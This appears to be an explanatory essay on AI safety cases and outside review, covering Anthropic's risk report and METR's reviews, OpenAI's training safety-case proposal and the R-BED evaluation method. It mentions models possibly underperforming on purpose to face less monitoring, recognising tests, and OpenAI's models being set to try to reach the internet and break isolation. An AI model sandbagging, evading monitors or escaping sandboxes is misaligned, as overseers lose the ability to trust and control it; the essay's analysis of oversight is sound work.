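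Anthropic also says it couldn't rule out that its models have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* notes the company's concern that the models might underperform to face less monitoring. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This is a better sign than the Nimrod's open hazards, though the company still considered the risk low enough to continue.

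METR published its review of the section on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after comments from Anthropic and says none of them altered its conclusions.

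Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR's position as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low. This is less reassuring than full agreement, because a reader who doubts an argument's method needs some other reason to accept its conclusion. METR had one source of its own, its spring study of Anthropic's agents for the Frontier Risk Report, but it finished that study before the period covered by the August report ended.

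The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's evidence, as described, supported its claims, but they had only the report to read and could not check that the description was accurate. For example, they could not confirm that a monitor had caught what Anthropic said it caught, or that the company had reported every unfavourable test. In another section of the same report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, up to April 2026. Someone who had reviewed only a description of those filters would have had little chance of noticing.

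The review also came more than two months after publication, too late to influence what Anthropic first told the public. Five days before the review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's employee-like access, which the company hopes will narrow the gap between what it and evaluators understand. The October reviewers, whom METR had engaged before that announcement, did not have this access.

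METR's review of another section gives some idea of the difference that access can make. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on METR's much deeper investigation of AI-assisted research at the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic therefore disagreed about a specific fact that should affect what the company does next. The two reviews covered different subjects, so access may not be the only reason the second went further.

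The clearest evidence that outside criticism can get a developer to revise its argument comes from METR's work on the previous risk report. In February, Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match. This is not enough to show that criticism also leads developers to change their safeguards or delay a model.

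### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

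A safety case for training has to cover a model that keeps changing. If OpenAI tests the model on Monday and trains it until Friday, the test result describes an earlier version of the model. The developer therefore needs to argue that nothing important has changed since the test, or stop and test again. It also can't wait until release to consider harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. If OpenAI had written "the test agents can't communicate" as a claim in a safety case, a reviewer could have looked for ways it might be false.

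OpenAI now does some of that searching with its own models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries and contact agents that should be isolated from them. OpenAI also reports introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to outside customers. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

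Much of OpenAI's argument depends on several layers of protection, including sandboxes (environments that restrict what a model can reach) and monitoring. As with redundant flight computers, the layers protect much less if one cause could defeat them all, such as a model that understands the whole defence. OpenAI's safety case therefore needs evidence about how the layers fail together, which separate tests of each layer can't provide.

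The plan is weaker on independent challenge. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but both belong to the organisation that wants the model. Apollo's assessment of four claims about subversion could challenge part of the argument from outside, but OpenAI would have to treat a bad result as a reason to stop or change the run.

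### When the evidence is missing

Even a careful reviewer often finds no good evidence for or against a claim. *R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design; Srivastava, 2026) proposes rules for such cases, including a requirement that nobody should treat an unresolved claim as safe. Under that rule, the Nimrod's open and unclassified hazards would have remained unresolved, regardless of the aircraft's 30-year service record.

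R-BED applies to a whole system as configured, rather than to the model alone. Srivastava divides the expected loss from one kind of failure into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm.

Suppose an AI agent that handles refunds makes a serious mistake in one request in 1,000. An approval step lets a fifth of those mistakes through, and each one that gets through costs $200. The expected loss is 0.001 × 0.2 × $200, or four cents a request, which is $40,000 over a million requests. If nobody has tested the approval step, it could let through anywhere from none of the mistakes to all of them, and the expected loss could be as high as $200,000. A good score on ordinary refunds doesn't reduce that uncertainty, because it measures only how often the agent makes mistakes.

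Srivastava would count a safeguard only after someone has shown that it works under realistic conditions. He would also classify a system by the harm it could do without its safeguards, so that a company can't escape the stricter rules by pointing to an untested filter. He keeps injuries and lost privacy out of the calculation because he doesn't think a company should be able to put a price on them and weigh it against its profits.

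Each piece of evidence also has an expiry date, a record of the exact configuration tested, and a list of what it depends on. If the medical chatbot's company relaxes its filter for drug doses, every result that relied on the filter expires, while results about opening hours remain valid. This is a practical way to handle configuration drift, because a company that had to discard all its evidence after each small change would soon stop recording the changes.

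Applied strictly, the rule could block almost everything, because every complex system has claims that nobody has resolved. But R-BED allows options between full approval and refusal, so a hospital could let the chatbot answer questions about appointments while it gathers evidence on chest pain. Srivastava, an independent researcher, has applied the method only to an artificial refund agent and says nobody has shown that it improves decisions. Reviewers would still have to think of a hazard before they could mark it as unresolved.
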